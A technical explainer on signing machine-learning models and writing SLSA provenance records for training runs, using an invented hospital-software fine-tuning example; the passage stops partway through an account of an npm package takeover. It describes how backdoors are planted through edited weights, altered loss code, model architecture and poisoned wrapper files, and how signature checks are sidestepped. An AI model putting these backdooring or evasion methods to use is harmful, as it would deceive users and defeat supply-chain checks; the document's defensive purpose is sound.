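# What a provenance record adds to model signing: compromised source control, compromised training and injected vulnerabilities

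## What a model signature proves and which attacks it leaves open

Model signing attaches a cryptographic signature to a machine-learning model's files, so that anyone who obtains them can check who published them and whether they have changed since they were signed. A provenance record describes how the model was made, identifying the system that ran the training and the inputs and settings it used. It is one kind of attestation, which is a signed, machine-readable statement about a file. Software engineers developed both tools for ordinary programs, where attackers had found ways to insert malicious code between the programmer and the customer, and are now applying them to models.

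Many organisations that use a model did not train it. Google (2025) describes at least three stages, usually handled by different teams and sometimes by different companies: training a large general model, adapting it to a task (fine-tuning), and building it into an application. Between stages the model sits on a hub, a repository such as Hugging Face or Kaggle. Whoever downloads it receives the weights, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour, and sometimes code as well. An analyst can take an ordinary program apart and understand it, but reading a model's weights reveals little. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, a Google white paper (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), points out that observers learn about a model only from the small fraction of possible inputs that they try. An attacker who plants a backdoor (hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker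 has chosen) can therefore expect it to survive inspection, and the recipient has to rely on evidence about where the model came from.

### Digests, signatures and the public log

A digest is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file's bytes. Any change to the file changes the digest. A model is often a directory of files (weights, configuration, the tokenizer that cuts text into units), so the signer needs to cover all of them. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released a format for doing this in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that the signer lists the digest of every file and signs the list. The signature sits in a separate file, so nobody has to repackage the model.

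A publisher signs a model with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The practical problem is managing the private key, which publishers leak or fail to replace. Hugging Face lets publishers sign their uploads with GPG, an older tool that leaves them to manage their own keys. Fewer than 2% of the models on the hub are signed this way, according to *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025).

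Sigstore, a free public service, lets publishers sign without a long-lived key. The publisher logs in with an identity provider such as Google or Microsoft and receives a token. The signing program generates a throwaway key pair and sends the token and the public key to Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, which issues a certificate, typically valid for about ten minutes, that ties the key to the publisher's identity. The program signs the digests and submits the signature and certificate to Rekor, a public append-only log that anyone can add to. Rekor returns a proof that the entry is in the log. The signature, certificate and proof go into a bundle next to the model, and the publisher no longer needs the private key. The identity can also belong to a machine. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a training workflow that signs the model under its own workload identity.

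Sigstore's verification command asks for the identity and identity provider that the checker expects. Unless the checker fixes these in advance, a valid signature means only that somebody signed. The log doesn't stop a thief or a rogue insider from signing in a publisher's name, but it creates a public entry that the publisher will find if they monitor the log. Meiklejohn and colleagues take this approach from Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that grew out of the 2011 hack of DigiNotar, a company that vouched for the identity of websites. The log also lets users confirm that they have the same version as everyone else and not a copy made for them alone.

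The effort of signing a model is hardly an objection any more. Google, NVIDIA and the security firm HiddenLayer released version 1.0 of a signing library under OpenSSF in April 2025. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) note in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* that the library also accepts ordinary keys and certificates. Meiklejohn and colleagues timed their implementation on a machine with 128 virtual processors. Llama-3.1-8B, at 30 gigabytes, took about a second and a half to hash and sign. Llama-3.1-405B, at nearly 2.3 terabytes, took 32 minutes, almost all of it spent computing digests. NVIDIA states that it signs each model version in the OpenSSF format.

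### A swapped model

In 2023, Huynh and Hardouin, two employees of the company Mithril Security, showed the kind of impersonation that a model signature is meant to reveal. For *PoisonGPT*, they took GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, and edited it with ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a method for overwriting a single fact in a trained model. When asked who first landed on the moon, the edited model answered Yuri Gagarin. They uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", one letter short of the real name. The accuracy of the two versions differed by only 0.1% on ToxiGen, a toxic language benchmark. ToxiGen is poorly suited to finding a false statement about the moon, but no hub can test every fact. The upload was a demonstration, and according to the AI Incident Database, its page warned visitors that it did not belong to the real EleutherAI.

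Google has claimed that signatures make attacks of this sort detectable, because the tampered model either fails verification or can be traced to the culprit. How well this works depends on which signer the user expects. Suppose EleutherAI had signed GPT-J-6B. If an attacker put edited weights next to the original signature, verification would fail because the digests would no longer match. If the attacker signed the edited weights under another account, the signature would be valid, but a user expecting EleutherAI would reject it. However, a user who mistook "EleuterAI" for the real group, the mistake PoisonGPT relied on, might well enter the false identity as the expected one, and verification would succeed. The log entry would still lead to the account behind the signature.

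Now suppose that the same edit had taken place inside EleutherAI. An insider alters the weights in the training system's storage, and the release script signs whatever it finds there. The digests match, the identity is correct, and the log entry is the one the publisher intended to make. Every check passes. Google (2025) attaches this very condition to its guarantee, which holds only if nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. Meiklejohn and colleagues put it more broadly: on its own, signing gives the user no information about what a model does or how anyone produced it. A correct signature is therefore compatible with any of the following:

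- someone changed the training code, in the repository or on its way out of it;
- someone interfered with the training job or with the machines that ran it;
- the job took in a poisoned dataset, a backdoored base model or a vulnerable package;
- the publisher meant the model to be harmful from the start.

Chaudhuri and colleagues want training frameworks to sign models as they save them. If a framework cannot do this, they want the hub to offer signing just before upload, which leaves the model unprotected between the end of training and the upload. Their library can also sign checkpoints, the intermediate copies of the weights saved during a long job, so that an attacker cannot make an interrupted job resume from a corrupted copy. This option is off by default because checkpoints are large and signing them causes delay. Signing earlier shortens the unprotected period, but a model produced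 by a corrupted training run can still carry a valid signature.

### The proposal of October 2023

Google's open-source security team addressed this gap in an October 2023 blog post. The team recommended Sigstore for signing and SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) for the rest. SLSA is an open specification of provenance records and the controls that make them believable. The team compared training a model to a software build, which turns source code and other inputs into a finished program. Training also turns inputs into an output, and the training data is one of its dependencies. The team argued that training can therefore be attacked in similar ways, and that a record that works for builds should work for training too. They named three attack vectors that signing leaves uncovered and a SLSA record could address: compromised source control, a compromised training process,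 and vulnerability injection.

The analogy oversimplifies how people train models. The post asserts that SLSA needs no special extensions for machine learning, but concedes that describing datasets and pretrained models, which are a large part of what goes into a model, will take more work. It offers existing build services such as GitHub Actions as a simple solution, but only for training that doesn't need specialised processors. The white paper, published half a year later, is more guarded. Chaudhuri and colleagues observe that training often consists of improvised steps that no central configuration records, that some training libraries let engineers feed new data or code into a running job, and that the higher SLSA levels are particularly hard to reach for models. These problems don't refute the proposal, but they do mean that the record a training job can produce today may contain less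 information than the record of an ordinary build.

The post also does not define "vulnerability injection", a phrase that seems to combine attacks and vulnerabilities, which security engineers tend to distinguish. Chaudhuri and colleagues follow the programmer Russ Cox in using "attack" for the deliberate alteration of software before delivery and "vulnerability" for a flaw that is often unintentional.

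Later material from the same team helps clarify what "Inject vulnerability" means. Google (2024), a set of slides from January 2024, shows all three vectors on one diagram, with separate labels for submitting bad code and for compromising source control, the training process and the hub. "Inject vulnerability" therefore most likely refers to the remaining group of inputs, "Databases, ML frameworks, …". The white paper also locates vulnerabilities in training frameworks. In October 2024 Maruseac (2024), a member of the Google team, gave a talk on retraining only the affected models after a framework is compromised, a use that the 2023 post had already suggested for a record. A workable definition of vulnerability injection is therefore the entry of a flaw or malicious component into a model or its training run through a dependency, whether or not anyone intended it. Dependencies are everything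 the run takes in besides its own code, including packages, frameworks, datasets and base models.

### Where attackers can intervene

A 2025 position paper by Meiklejohn and colleagues at the machine-learning conference ICML develops the analogy systematically. Training code corresponds to source code, training to the build, the model to the finished package, and training data to part of the dependencies. The table takes its cases from the paper and its names for the attack points from their conference slides. It uses names instead of letters because the lettering is inconsistent. In the paper's text, D stands for an attack on training and E for a compromised dependency, while the slides reverse the two. In version 1.2 of SLSA, D stands for a threat from the build parameters, and dependencies no longer have a letter.

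| Attack point | Cases in the paper | Does checking the signature catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Submitting an unauthorised change | None | No |
| Compromising the source repository | None | No |
| Training from modified source | None | No |
| Using a compromised dependency | Attacks on the frameworks PyTorch and TensorFlow; poisoned data and base models | No |
| Compromising the training process | ByteDance reportedly dismissed an intern for interfering with training | No |
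| Uploading a modified model | 1,681 leaked Hugging Face access tokens, which thieves could have used to upload under other people's names | Yes, unless the stolen credentials also allow signing |
| Compromising the hub | None, though the paper considers it easy for an insider | Yes |
| Choosing a compromised model | Look-alike accounts; PoisonGPT; over a hundred instances of malware on Hugging Face | Only if the user expects the right identity |

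The paper itself claims that signing protects against two of these points, the upload of a modified model and the compromise of the hub. The other answers in the last column follow from how verification works. The evidence is thin on the source side, where the paper cites no incident involving a model. That may reflect the field's focus on poisoned data, and it isn't a sign of safety. Training from modified source is also hard to classify under Google's three labels, because the job can run on code from somewhere else even when the repository is intact and the training platform is sound.

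### SLSA's levels and tracks

SLSA began as Google's internal system for controlling what runs on its production machines. Google published it in 2021 and then handed it to OpenSSF. The Build Levels in the current SLSA specification grade how trustworthy a provenance record is. At Build Level 1, the record helps catch honest mistakes, such as a release from the wrong version of the code, but it may be incomplete and unsigned and is trivial to forge. At Build Level 2, a hosted platform generates and signs the record, so forging it takes a deliberate attack, though possibly an easy one. At Build Level 3, the platform also isolates runs from one another and prevents them from accessing its signing key, which makes forgery too difficult for most adversaries. For a model, the platform is the training platform, which runs the training job and writes the record. A level applies to only one artifact,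 so a model at Build Level 3 can be built on a base model that has no provenance record.

Version 1.0 of the SLSA specification dropped its requirements for source code. Version 1.2, which SLSA (2025) announced that November, restored them as the Source Track. This track grades the evidence for how each revision of a repository was made and whether it followed the process its owner set. Source Level 2 centres on history and provenance, and Source Level 3 on the continuous enforcement of technical controls. No level certifies the quality of the code. Because the track applies to the revisions of a single repository, it will usually cover the training code but miss a dataset stored elsewhere. A Dependency Track is still in draft, as is a Build Environment Track for detecting tampering with build machines, so SLSA has no finished scale for vulnerability injection.

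These controls act at different times. A mandatory review can stop a malicious change before it reaches the training code. A record that identifies an unexpected repository comes too late to stop the training, but a recipient who checks it has grounds to refuse the model. If somebody discovers a flaw in a framework a year after release, the record will have passed every check, but people can still use it to find the models that need retraining. An assessment of each threat therefore has to establish whether the controls prevent the attack, checking the record exposes it, or the record only helps people trace it afterwards.

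## Writing a provenance record for a training run

A provenance record can expose an attack only if it includes the affected input or setting. Whoever sets up the training platform therefore decides much of what a recipient can check. SLSA recommends a record format for software builds in general, so a team that trains models has to work out what to put in each field.

The record has three layers. The outermost is an envelope, which carries the signature. The envelope contains a statement, whose `subject` field lists the files that the record is about. The statement also contains a predicate, which describes how those files were produced. The predicate covers the inputs first, then the particular run.

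### The fields, with an example

In this invented example, Quillmere, a company that makes hospital software, wants a model that summarises discharge letters. It fine-tunes Heron-7B, an open model from the research group Heron Lab. When the job finishes, Quillmere's training platform writes the following record. The table shortens each digest to four characters.

| Field | Entry in Quillmere's record | Status in the specification |
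|---|---|---|
| `subject` | Quillmere Summariser, digest `c5d0` | Required; the job may report it |
| `buildType` | Quillmere fine-tuning job, version 1 | Required from Build Level 1 |
| `externalParameters` | Repository `quillmere/summariser`, branch `main`; container image `trainer`, version 5; dataset `letters`, version 3; base model Heron-7B; learning rate 0.00002; three epochs; batch size 64; random seed 17 | Required from Build Level 1; complete at Build Level 3 |
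| `internalParameters` | Eight processors, their type and driver version | Optional |
| `resolvedDependencies` | Code commit `7c2e`; container `91ab`; dataset `d04f`; base model `3e88` | Optional; best effort at every level |
| `builder.id` | Quillmere training platform, batch mode | Required from Build Level 1 |
| `metadata` | Run 4182, with start and finish times | Optional |
| `byproducts` | Digests of the training log and the full configuration | Optional |

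The `subject` ties the record to one model by its digest. The platform does not have to verify this digest, because a false one gains an attacker nothing. An attacker could train from their own repository and report `c5d0`, the digest of Quillmere's real model. The record would then show the attacker's repository next to that digest, and anyone who expects Quillmere's repository would reject it.

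The `buildType` identifies the kind of job and determines how the parameters are interpreted. It should point to a readable description that lists the permitted parameters, explains how to start the job and gives a complete example. Details that are the same for every run belong in this description, which keeps the individual records short.

The `externalParameters` are the values the team sets when it starts the job. SLSA treats them as untrusted, so a recipient has to compare them with expectations, the values the recipient fixed in advance, and should reject any parameter they don't recognise. A long list of parameters therefore makes a record harder to check, and a list of commands is the worst case because it changes with every run. The specification advises teams to keep such settings in a file in the source repository, where the digest of the commit covers them. Quillmere could do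 this with its learning rate, but it tries several values and finds it easier to pass them at launch. A recipient might then accept any learning rate between two limits and still require an exact match for the repository. The team can leave out a parameter such as the job's priority in the queue, once it has made sure that the parameter has no effect on security.

The `internalParameters` are values that the platform chooses. Recipients need not check them, since they already trust the platform, but anyone repeating the run will need them. The same setting can belong in either field, depending on who chooses it. Seed 17, which starts the random number generator, is an external parameter because an engineer chose it, but it would be internal if the platform had drawn it.

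The `resolvedDependencies` record what the names in the parameters referred to at the time of the run. The branch `main` moves with every change to the code, so the record also gives the commit, `7c2e`, which always identifies the same code. Datasets need this even more than code because, as Chaudhuri and colleagues observe, teams often clean, copy or extend a dataset without giving it a new version number.

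The `builder.id` represents everything a recipient has to trust for the run and the record to be genuine, including the platform's hardware and staff. The recipient determines the Build Level from this field alone, so a platform with several modes of differing security needs must have an identifier for each. Quillmere's platform has a batch mode, which runs jobs without interactive access, and a notebook mode, in which engineers type commands during the run. A recipient can accept batch mode and refuse notebook mode only if their identifiers differ. The recipient should also specify which signers it accepts for each platform, so that it doesn't accept a valid signature from one service for a run on another.

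An investigator can use the run number and times in `metadata` to find the logs. The files in `byproducts` are not part of the model but may also help the investigator. A team that needs more can add fields with its own prefix, such as `quillmere_datasetLicence`. Software that checks the record ignores unrecognised fields, so an added field must not change the meaning of a standard one.

### Who writes and signs the record

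From SLSA Build Level 2, the platform's control plane, which starts jobs and which the team cannot alter, must generate and sign the record. Anyone who can change the training script could change the record if the script wrote and signed it as its last step, although that would be the easiest arrangement. The job may still supply the output digest and any field that the SLSA specification does not require, such as the dependency list at Build Level 2. Build Level 3 has stricter requirements against forgery but allows the same exceptions. The platform's documentation should state which fields come from the job unverified, and a recipient who relies on the dataset digest needs to check whether it is one of them.

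For models, the difficulty is finding a control plane that can run the job. Chaudhuri and colleagues conclude that high assurance will take reusable training services that the person starting the job does not control and that support specialised processors. In the meantime a team may connect its own machines to a hosted build service. Whether the result deserves a given level depends on where the record originates:

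- If the hosted service writes the record and only hands tasks to the team's machine, SLSA places no requirements on the machine.
- If the machine writes the record, all the requirements fall on the machine.
- If both contribute information, or the service lends the machine its credentials, the requirements apply to both.

The hosted service can thus produce a hard-to-forge record of work done on an unsecured machine. A careful team would give such runs their own `builder.id`.

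The platform's signature on the record does not replace the publisher's signature on the model. Chaudhuri and colleagues distinguish the trainer, who starts the job, from the publisher, who uploads the result, and note that the trainer may not trust the publisher or the company's internal storage. At Quillmere, the platform signs the record when the job ends, and the release team signs the model before upload. A recipient should check both signatures and confirm that they cover the same files. Inside Google, the signed record ties a model to the service account that trained it, which identifies an application rather than a person. Google intends to check all its models against the expected signing keys, so that an insider cannot overwrite a model's weights unnoticed.

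### The digest of a dataset

Quillmere's dataset consists of 1,200 files, but the record needs one digest for all of them. SLSA accepts a directory as a single artifact if someone turns it into one sequence of bytes, and leaves the method open. The following procedure works, and the OpenSSF signing format uses much the same idea for models:

1. Compute the digest of every file.
2. Write a list with one line per file, giving its path within the dataset and its digest.
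3. Sort the lines by path.
4. Compute the digest of the list.

Sorting is necessary because two machines may list the same directory in different orders. The team should keep the list as well as the final digest, because the digest alone shows that the data changed but not which file. The description of the build type should explain the procedure so that others can repeat it. If the platform reads the files from shared storage to compute the digest and the job reads them again an hour later, someone could swap them in between. The platform should therefore copy the data first, take the digest of the copy and give the job only that copy.

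A digest over files depends on how the data is packaged. If Quillmere exports the same letters into larger files, the digest changes. Chaudhuri and colleagues are considering Croissant, a format for describing datasets, as a standard form to put a dataset in before computing its digest. They also leave open how much detail to record. A record that commits to every item would support proofs that a given item was in the data, but it is larger and takes more effort to produce than one that only names the dataset. Some data, such as search logs that a service writes continuously, has no stable version. A team that trains on such data could freeze a copy, although the white paper suggests only that this kind of data may need a more specialised approach.

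The white paper recommends storing transformed data as a new dataset with its own record, which links to the original. Quillmere removes patients' names before training, so `d04f` is the digest of the anonymised letters, and a second record links them to the raw export. Human feedback should be recorded the same way. When people's ratings of a model's answers alter its weights during training, a malicious rater can influence the model much as poisoned data can.

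### Runs that stop and resume

Suppose a machine fails after the second of the three epochs, and Quillmere restarts the job from a checkpoint. SLSA counts every artifact that a run fetches as a dependency, so the checkpoint is one. The clearest solution is to write two records. The record of run 4182 has the checkpoint, digest `a7f1`, as its subject. The record of run 4183 has the finished model as its subject and lists `a7f1` among its dependencies, along with the code, container, dataset and base model. If an engineer lowered the learning rate before the restart, the second record shows the new value, whereas a single record with one set of parameters would hide the change.

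The checkpoint has to contain the weights, the optimiser's state, the position in the dataset and the state of the random number generator. The optimiser, the part of the training program that adjusts the weights, keeps running averages that affect later steps. The dataset position and generator state are needed because seed 17 describes only how the first run began. The digest should cover all of these files. A crashed job cannot write a record, so the platform has to produce one whenever it saves a checkpoint from which training might resume.

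A pretraining job may save hundreds of checkpoints, and a team may prefer to treat the whole job as a single run. The checkpoint store would then resemble a build cache, which in software engineering is a store of intermediate results. Build Level 3 allows caches only if no run can plant false entries for another and the output is identical with or without the cache. A store to which only the control plane can write would meet the first condition. Training may well fail the second, because an interrupted run and an uninterrupted one often end with slightly different weights. A team can avoid this problem by writing two records instead of one.

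If a training library lets engineers add data or code to a running job, a platform at Build Level 3 must either block these additions or record each one as an external parameter. A recipient who did not expect the extra parameter would reject the model, so a team that makes legitimate additions has to announce them or restart the job from a checkpoint with the new inputs.

### Chaining the records

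A fine-tuned model usually has several steps behind it. Chaudhuri and colleagues want a separate record for fine-tuning, for saving the weights in a file format and for quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision so that the model runs on smaller hardware. Each step makes a new artifact. The output digest of one record then reappears as an input digest in the next. For Quillmere's model the chain looks like this:

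| Step | Who runs it | Model that goes in | Model that comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Heron Lab | None | `3e88` |
| Fine-tuning | Quillmere | `3e88` | `c5d0` |
| Conversion to 4-bit weights | Quillmere | `c5d0` | `f26b` |

Quillmere's customers download `f26b`, so without the conversion record, they have a fine-tuning record for a file they never received. The conversion record should also include the tool's version and settings, because nobody can repeat the conversion without them.

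Matching works only if both sides computed the digest the same way. If Heron Lab's record lists each weight file separately and Quillmere's lists one digest for the whole directory, a program will find no connection between identical models. In that case, Quillmere should list a digest for each of the base model's files.

Quillmere can reach Build Level 3 for its own step even if Heron Lab has published no record. SLSA's reason for this rule is that if a level also applied to all dependencies, nobody could make progress until everyone upstream had finished. The recipient therefore has to decide how far back to look. Without a record for pretraining, `3e88` still establishes which base model Quillmere used, but not how Heron Lab made it.

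Publishers who do not want to reveal their datasets or suppliers can let a trusted party check the full records and issue a verification summary, which is a signed statement of the result. The summary can include a count of the dependencies at each level. If the count is missing, the recipient learns nothing about the dependencies from the summary.

### Which files the subject has to cover

Quillmere's release directory contains the weights, the model's configuration, the tokenizer, a prompt template and a script, `postprocess.py`, that formats the summary. Recording only the weights is risky, even though they take up nearly all the space. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) changed what users see without touching the weights.

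They altered the wrapper and the metadata, two kinds of file that are often distributed with a model. The wrapper is code that builds the prompt and edits the response, and the metadata is a settings file that the wrapper reads. They hid a marker in the wrapper and put two digests in the metadata, where they would look like harmless strings to anyone who inspected the file. At run time, the wrapper computed a keyed digest of the marker, using a secret key, and an ordinary digest of its own text. If both matched the digests in the metadata, the wrapper changed the model's response before passing it on.

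The condition worked as designed on all fifteen models tested. Without a defence, the altered output reached the user in 91% to 100% of cases on the five models in the main comparison. The alterations were deliberately mild, such as an inserted banner or disclaimer, and would hardly have shown up in ordinary performance tests. For example, accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 13.7% to 13.4%.

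Arif and colleagues then tried Sigstore signing with the wrapper and metadata left out of the signature. The altered output still appeared in 75% to 82% of cases. The drop is odd, since a signature cannot affect files it doesn't cover. The researchers attribute such differences to the way outputs were displayed, parsed and filtered, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Signing the complete bundle stops the attack, but only if the recipient expects the original publisher's signature. This conclusion also follows from how signatures work, not from a measurement. In practice, the attack is limited because the attacker has to get the secret key to wherever the wrapper runs. A simpler trigger in the wrapper alone needs no secret key, but the researchers found it easy to detect.

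Even with these reservations, the `subject` should cover every file that the serving program reads or runs to turn the user's input into output. So for Quillmere, `c5d0` is the digest of a list of all the files in the release directory, made in the same way as the dataset digest.

Hand-written files such as `postprocess.py` are harder to include because the training run did not create them. Quillmere can have the job copy the script from commit `7c2e` into the release directory, so that the recorded source covers both the script and the training code. If another team maintains the script, a separate packaging step is better. Its record would list the trained weights and the script's own commit as inputs and the release directory as the output. Neither record covers a wrapper that Quillmere's customers write themselves, so the customers need to protect it on their own systems.

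### When the dependency list is incomplete

The format's most important weakness is in `resolvedDependencies`, the field on which a model depends most. In SLSA 1.2, the completeness of this field is best effort through Build Level 3, and the specification does not require anyone to verify the entries. A record can therefore meet Build Level 3, the highest current level, and leave out the dataset, although that level does require a full list of external parameters.

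Suppose the training code in commit `7c2e` downloads 2,000 extra example summaries from a public hub when it starts. Nobody passed them as a parameter, and the platform did not register the download as an input, so they are missing from the record. This omission causes three problems. If an attacker replaces the examples on the hub, the record looks the same as it would for a clean run and passes every check. If somebody discovers the poisoning a year later and searches all records for the affected dataset, the search will miss Quillmere's model. And a recipient who wants to examine the records of all the inputs has no link to the one for these examples. Someone who reads the code would find the download command, but if the hub has since changed the file, they could not tell from the command which version the job received.

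The recipient cannot tell from the list itself whether it is complete. An earlier version of the format had a field that stated this, but version 1.0 removed it, so the recipient now has to consult the documentation for the builder named in `builder.id`. The first draft of SLSA had a fourth level, which required a complete list of dependencies and allowed builds to use only declared inputs. These requirements may return in a future Build Level 4.

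A producer can do better than the specification demands. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe three ways to capture inputs:

- Libraries that load data and save checkpoints can log each file they handle. This fails when a job reads a file by some other route.
- The platform can search the storage system's logs, which record every access. Such logs are thorough, but it is often hard to tell which access belonged to which model.
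- A sandbox, a closed environment, can give the job only the inputs on a declared list and record each one. The organisation then has to make every team use it.

The sandbox is the best choice for Quillmere's job. The platform copies in the code, container, dataset and base model, then disconnects the job from the network. The hidden download would then fail, and an engineer would have to declare the extra examples before the job could run. A long pretraining job spread over many machines is harder to confine, and Google has been exploring storage logs as an alternative to relying on the training platform to list every input. A team that cannot confine a job should at least state in the platform's documentation which kinds of input the list may miss.

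### Other formats

An alternative to a provenance record is a machine-learning bill of materials. A bill of materials lists a product's components, and the CycloneDX standard for such lists has a version for machine learning. In a 2024 white paper, Chaudhuri and colleagues called the choice between the two formats an open question for the industry. Their view, which they described as open to change, was that a provenance record can hold the same supply-chain information and that a model card, the document in which publishers describe a model and its uses, usually contains the rest.

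SLSA gives more weight to the difference between a bill of materials and a provenance record. A bill of materials lists components in detail because people use it to look for known vulnerabilities and check licences. A provenance record is less detailed because the control plane writes it and has information mainly about what enters the platform from outside. Quillmere's record, for example, has one entry for container `91ab`, which may hold two hundred software packages. When somebody finds a flaw in one of them, Quillmere needs the container's bill of materials to learn that the container is affected, and then the provenance record to find the models trained with that container. A provenance record can also describe how a bill of materials was made.

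The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, published a paper on signing machine-learning artifacts in 2025. A plain signature over a file carries very little information, so the signer and recipient must agree beforehand on whether it means, for example, "we published this" or "this passed our tests". An attestation such as a provenance record states that meaning explicitly, and the signature only establishes who made the statement.

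*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a wider scope than a SLSA record for a training run, which stops at the finished files. It covers the origin of training data, the signing of weights, the verification of quantized models, deployment, and the signing of each output so that a user could trace an answer to the model version that produced it. Sharif submitted the draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, and aims for it to become a formal standard. The March 2026 draft carried an expiry date of 2 October 2026, so anyone planning to build on it should first check for a newer version.

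## Compromised source control

Quillmere's record ties the summariser to the repository `quillmere/summariser` and to commit `7c2e`. A commit is a saved version of the code, and developers add new ones by pushing them to a branch such as `main`. An attacker who wants to change the model through its code can do so in three ways:

- train from code outside the official branch, such as a private copy of the repository;
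- change the official repository through its administrator settings or the server that hosts it;
- push a malicious commit through an account with permission to push, whether the account is stolen or the attacker's own.

A recipient who compares the provenance record with the source they expect can detect that a model was trained with code from outside the official branch, because the recorded repository, branch or commit won't match. If the attacker's commit is in the official branch, the record identifies it correctly and the recipient sees no mismatch.

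### What altered training code can do

A small change to the training code can plant a backdoor while the dataset stays clean. During training, the loss function measures how far the model's output is from the desired one, and the optimiser adjusts the weights to reduce this error. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2021) showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor by altering the loss computation. The altered code copies training examples, inserts a trigger into the copies, pairs them with the output the attacker wants and adds the model's error on them to the loss. The attacker needs no access to the dataset, the training machines or the finished model.

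At Quillmere, such code could insert a rare phrase into copies of the discharge letters and train the model to leave out the patient's allergies whenever the phrase appears. The altered copies would exist only in memory during the run, so the dataset digest `d04f` would be correct and an inspector who read all 1,200 files would find nothing wrong. Only the commit in the record would differ from a clean run's.

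The code that defines a model's architecture (its layers and the connections between them) can also contain a backdoor. *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles* (Langford et al., 2025) studies backdoors made of ordinary components that detect a trigger in the input and carry a signal to the output. Such a backdoor is part of the model's structure, so it survives retraining on clean data unless the developer repairs the definition before retraining. Quillmere reuses the architecture of Heron-7B, so the file that defines it may come from Heron Lab and not from Quillmere's own repository. In that case, Quillmere's record covers the file only if the base model's digest, `3e88`, covers it.

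### Training from code outside the official branch

Suppose a Quillmere engineer copies the repository to `nightowl/summariser`, alters the loss function there and starts a job on the company's platform. Developers call such a copy a fork. The platform's control plane fetches the code and writes the record, so the engineer cannot choose which repository appears in it. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* describes this attack and several variants for ordinary software. Applied to Quillmere, they look like this:

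| What the attacker trains from | What the record contains | What the recipient compares |
|---|---|---|
| A fork | `nightowl/summariser` | The repository |
| An unprotected branch | Branch `experiment`, or a commit that is not in the history of `main` | The branch, or the commit against that history |
| Code edited after the download | A source other than the official repository | The repository |
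| Official code with an unofficial setting | An extra or altered external parameter | Every external parameter |

The comparison can detect edited code only if the platform fetches the code itself. If Quillmere's platform accepted a folder from an engineer's laptop and copied the commit identifier from a file in that folder, the record could contain `7c2e` even though the engineer had changed the script since that commit. A platform that has to accept local folders should record them as such, so that recipients can refuse the result.

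Matching the repository's name is not always enough either. npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages, has a feature called trusted publishing, which lets a maintainer authorise one GitHub repository to publish a package. The repository's automated release workflow receives a credential that expires within minutes, instead of using a stored password. Researchers at Bloom Security found that npm identified the repository only by name. Maintainers of more than 1,500 packages had left an authorised name free by renaming, moving or deleting a repository or account (Help Net Security, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*, 2026). An attacker could register the name, add a workflow and publish a new version with a valid provenance record. Bloom tried this only on its own packages, and nobody knows whether attackers ever did it.

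GitHub also gives every repository and owner a permanent number, which npm did not check. According to npm's documentation, it now binds the authorisation to the repository's permanent identity at the first successful release. The same precaution makes sense for models. If Quillmere renamed its account to `quillmere-health`, a stranger might be able to register `quillmere` and create a new `summariser` repository there. The platform should therefore include the permanent numbers in the record, and recipients should compare them as well as the name.

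An official workflow can also fetch a stranger's code. On 28 August 2026 an attacker published ten malicious versions of a package with 671,000 monthly downloads. According to SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud Strikes Again* (2026), any GitHub user could propose a change from a fork and start the package's release workflow by posting the comment "npm publish". The workflow then downloaded and ran the code from the fork. If a platform recorded only the workflow's repository, such a run would look official. Quillmere's sandbox would prevent the download, because the job has no network access.

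Finally, an attacker may try to change the expectations. If recipients look up the permitted repository in a configuration file that one Quillmere engineer can edit, that engineer can add the fork to the file and then train a model from the fork. SLSA's remedy is to require a second person to approve any change to recorded expectations.

### Changes made through the repository's server

A company's rules for its engineers may not restrict whoever runs the server that stores its code. SLSA lists a known attack on the project behind the programming language PHP. The attacker compromised the project's own server for Git, the system most developers use to store their code, and inserted two malicious commits.

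An attacker with the same access at Quillmere could add a commit, `b8e0`, to `main` without the approval that engineers need. The training platform would fetch the commit from the correct repository and record it accurately, so a recipient who checked only the repository and branch would accept the model. A recipient who checked for the approved commit would reject the model, provided that Quillmere had announced that commit somewhere the attacker could not edit.

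Even an administrator cannot change the code in commit `7c2e` without changing the identifier, because Git computes the identifier from the contents. They have to create a new commit and move the branch to it. This protection depends on the strength of the digest function, and Git has long used SHA-1, for which attackers can construct two different files with the same digest. SLSA describes an attacker who has a harmless file reviewed and then builds from a malicious file with the same digest. It recommends a stronger function such as SHA-256.

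The author and date of a commit are much weaker evidence, since whoever creates the commit can enter any name and time. The server's log of pushes is more reliable, but an attacker who controls the server may be able to edit that too. Quillmere should send a copy of the log to a separate system as each push arrives.

### Malicious commits from trusted accounts

An attacker with a working account can commit malicious code without breaking into anything. SLSA's example is SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency exchange, where a contractor with repository access pushed a commit that redirected money to themselves. In two attacks on npm packages in 2026, the malicious releases carried valid provenance records that identified the attacker's commit.

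#### The keyv takeover of 4 August

Keyv is a small storage library with more than 150 million downloads a week. *ChainDrop npm Worm* (Likhith, 2026), an investigation for the security firm StepSecurity, concludes that an attacker took over the maintainer's GitHub account. The attacker added a program that ran whenever someone installed the package and stole passwords and access tokens from the machine.

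Datadog Security Labs' *'ChainDrop' worm compromises hundreds of popular npm packages* (2026) provides the best evidence of how the code entered the repository, using a public archive of GitHub events. Between 09:14 and 09:18 UTC, `main` moved to a malicious commit with no record of a merged pull request, the usual way to propose and review a change. At 09:35 the project's own release workflow published keyv 6.0.0. Likhith dates the malicious push to 09:02. Snyk's *Inside the keyv npm Compromise* (2026) explains most of the difference. The commit stores 09:02 as its author time, but it also has a later time of 09:17.

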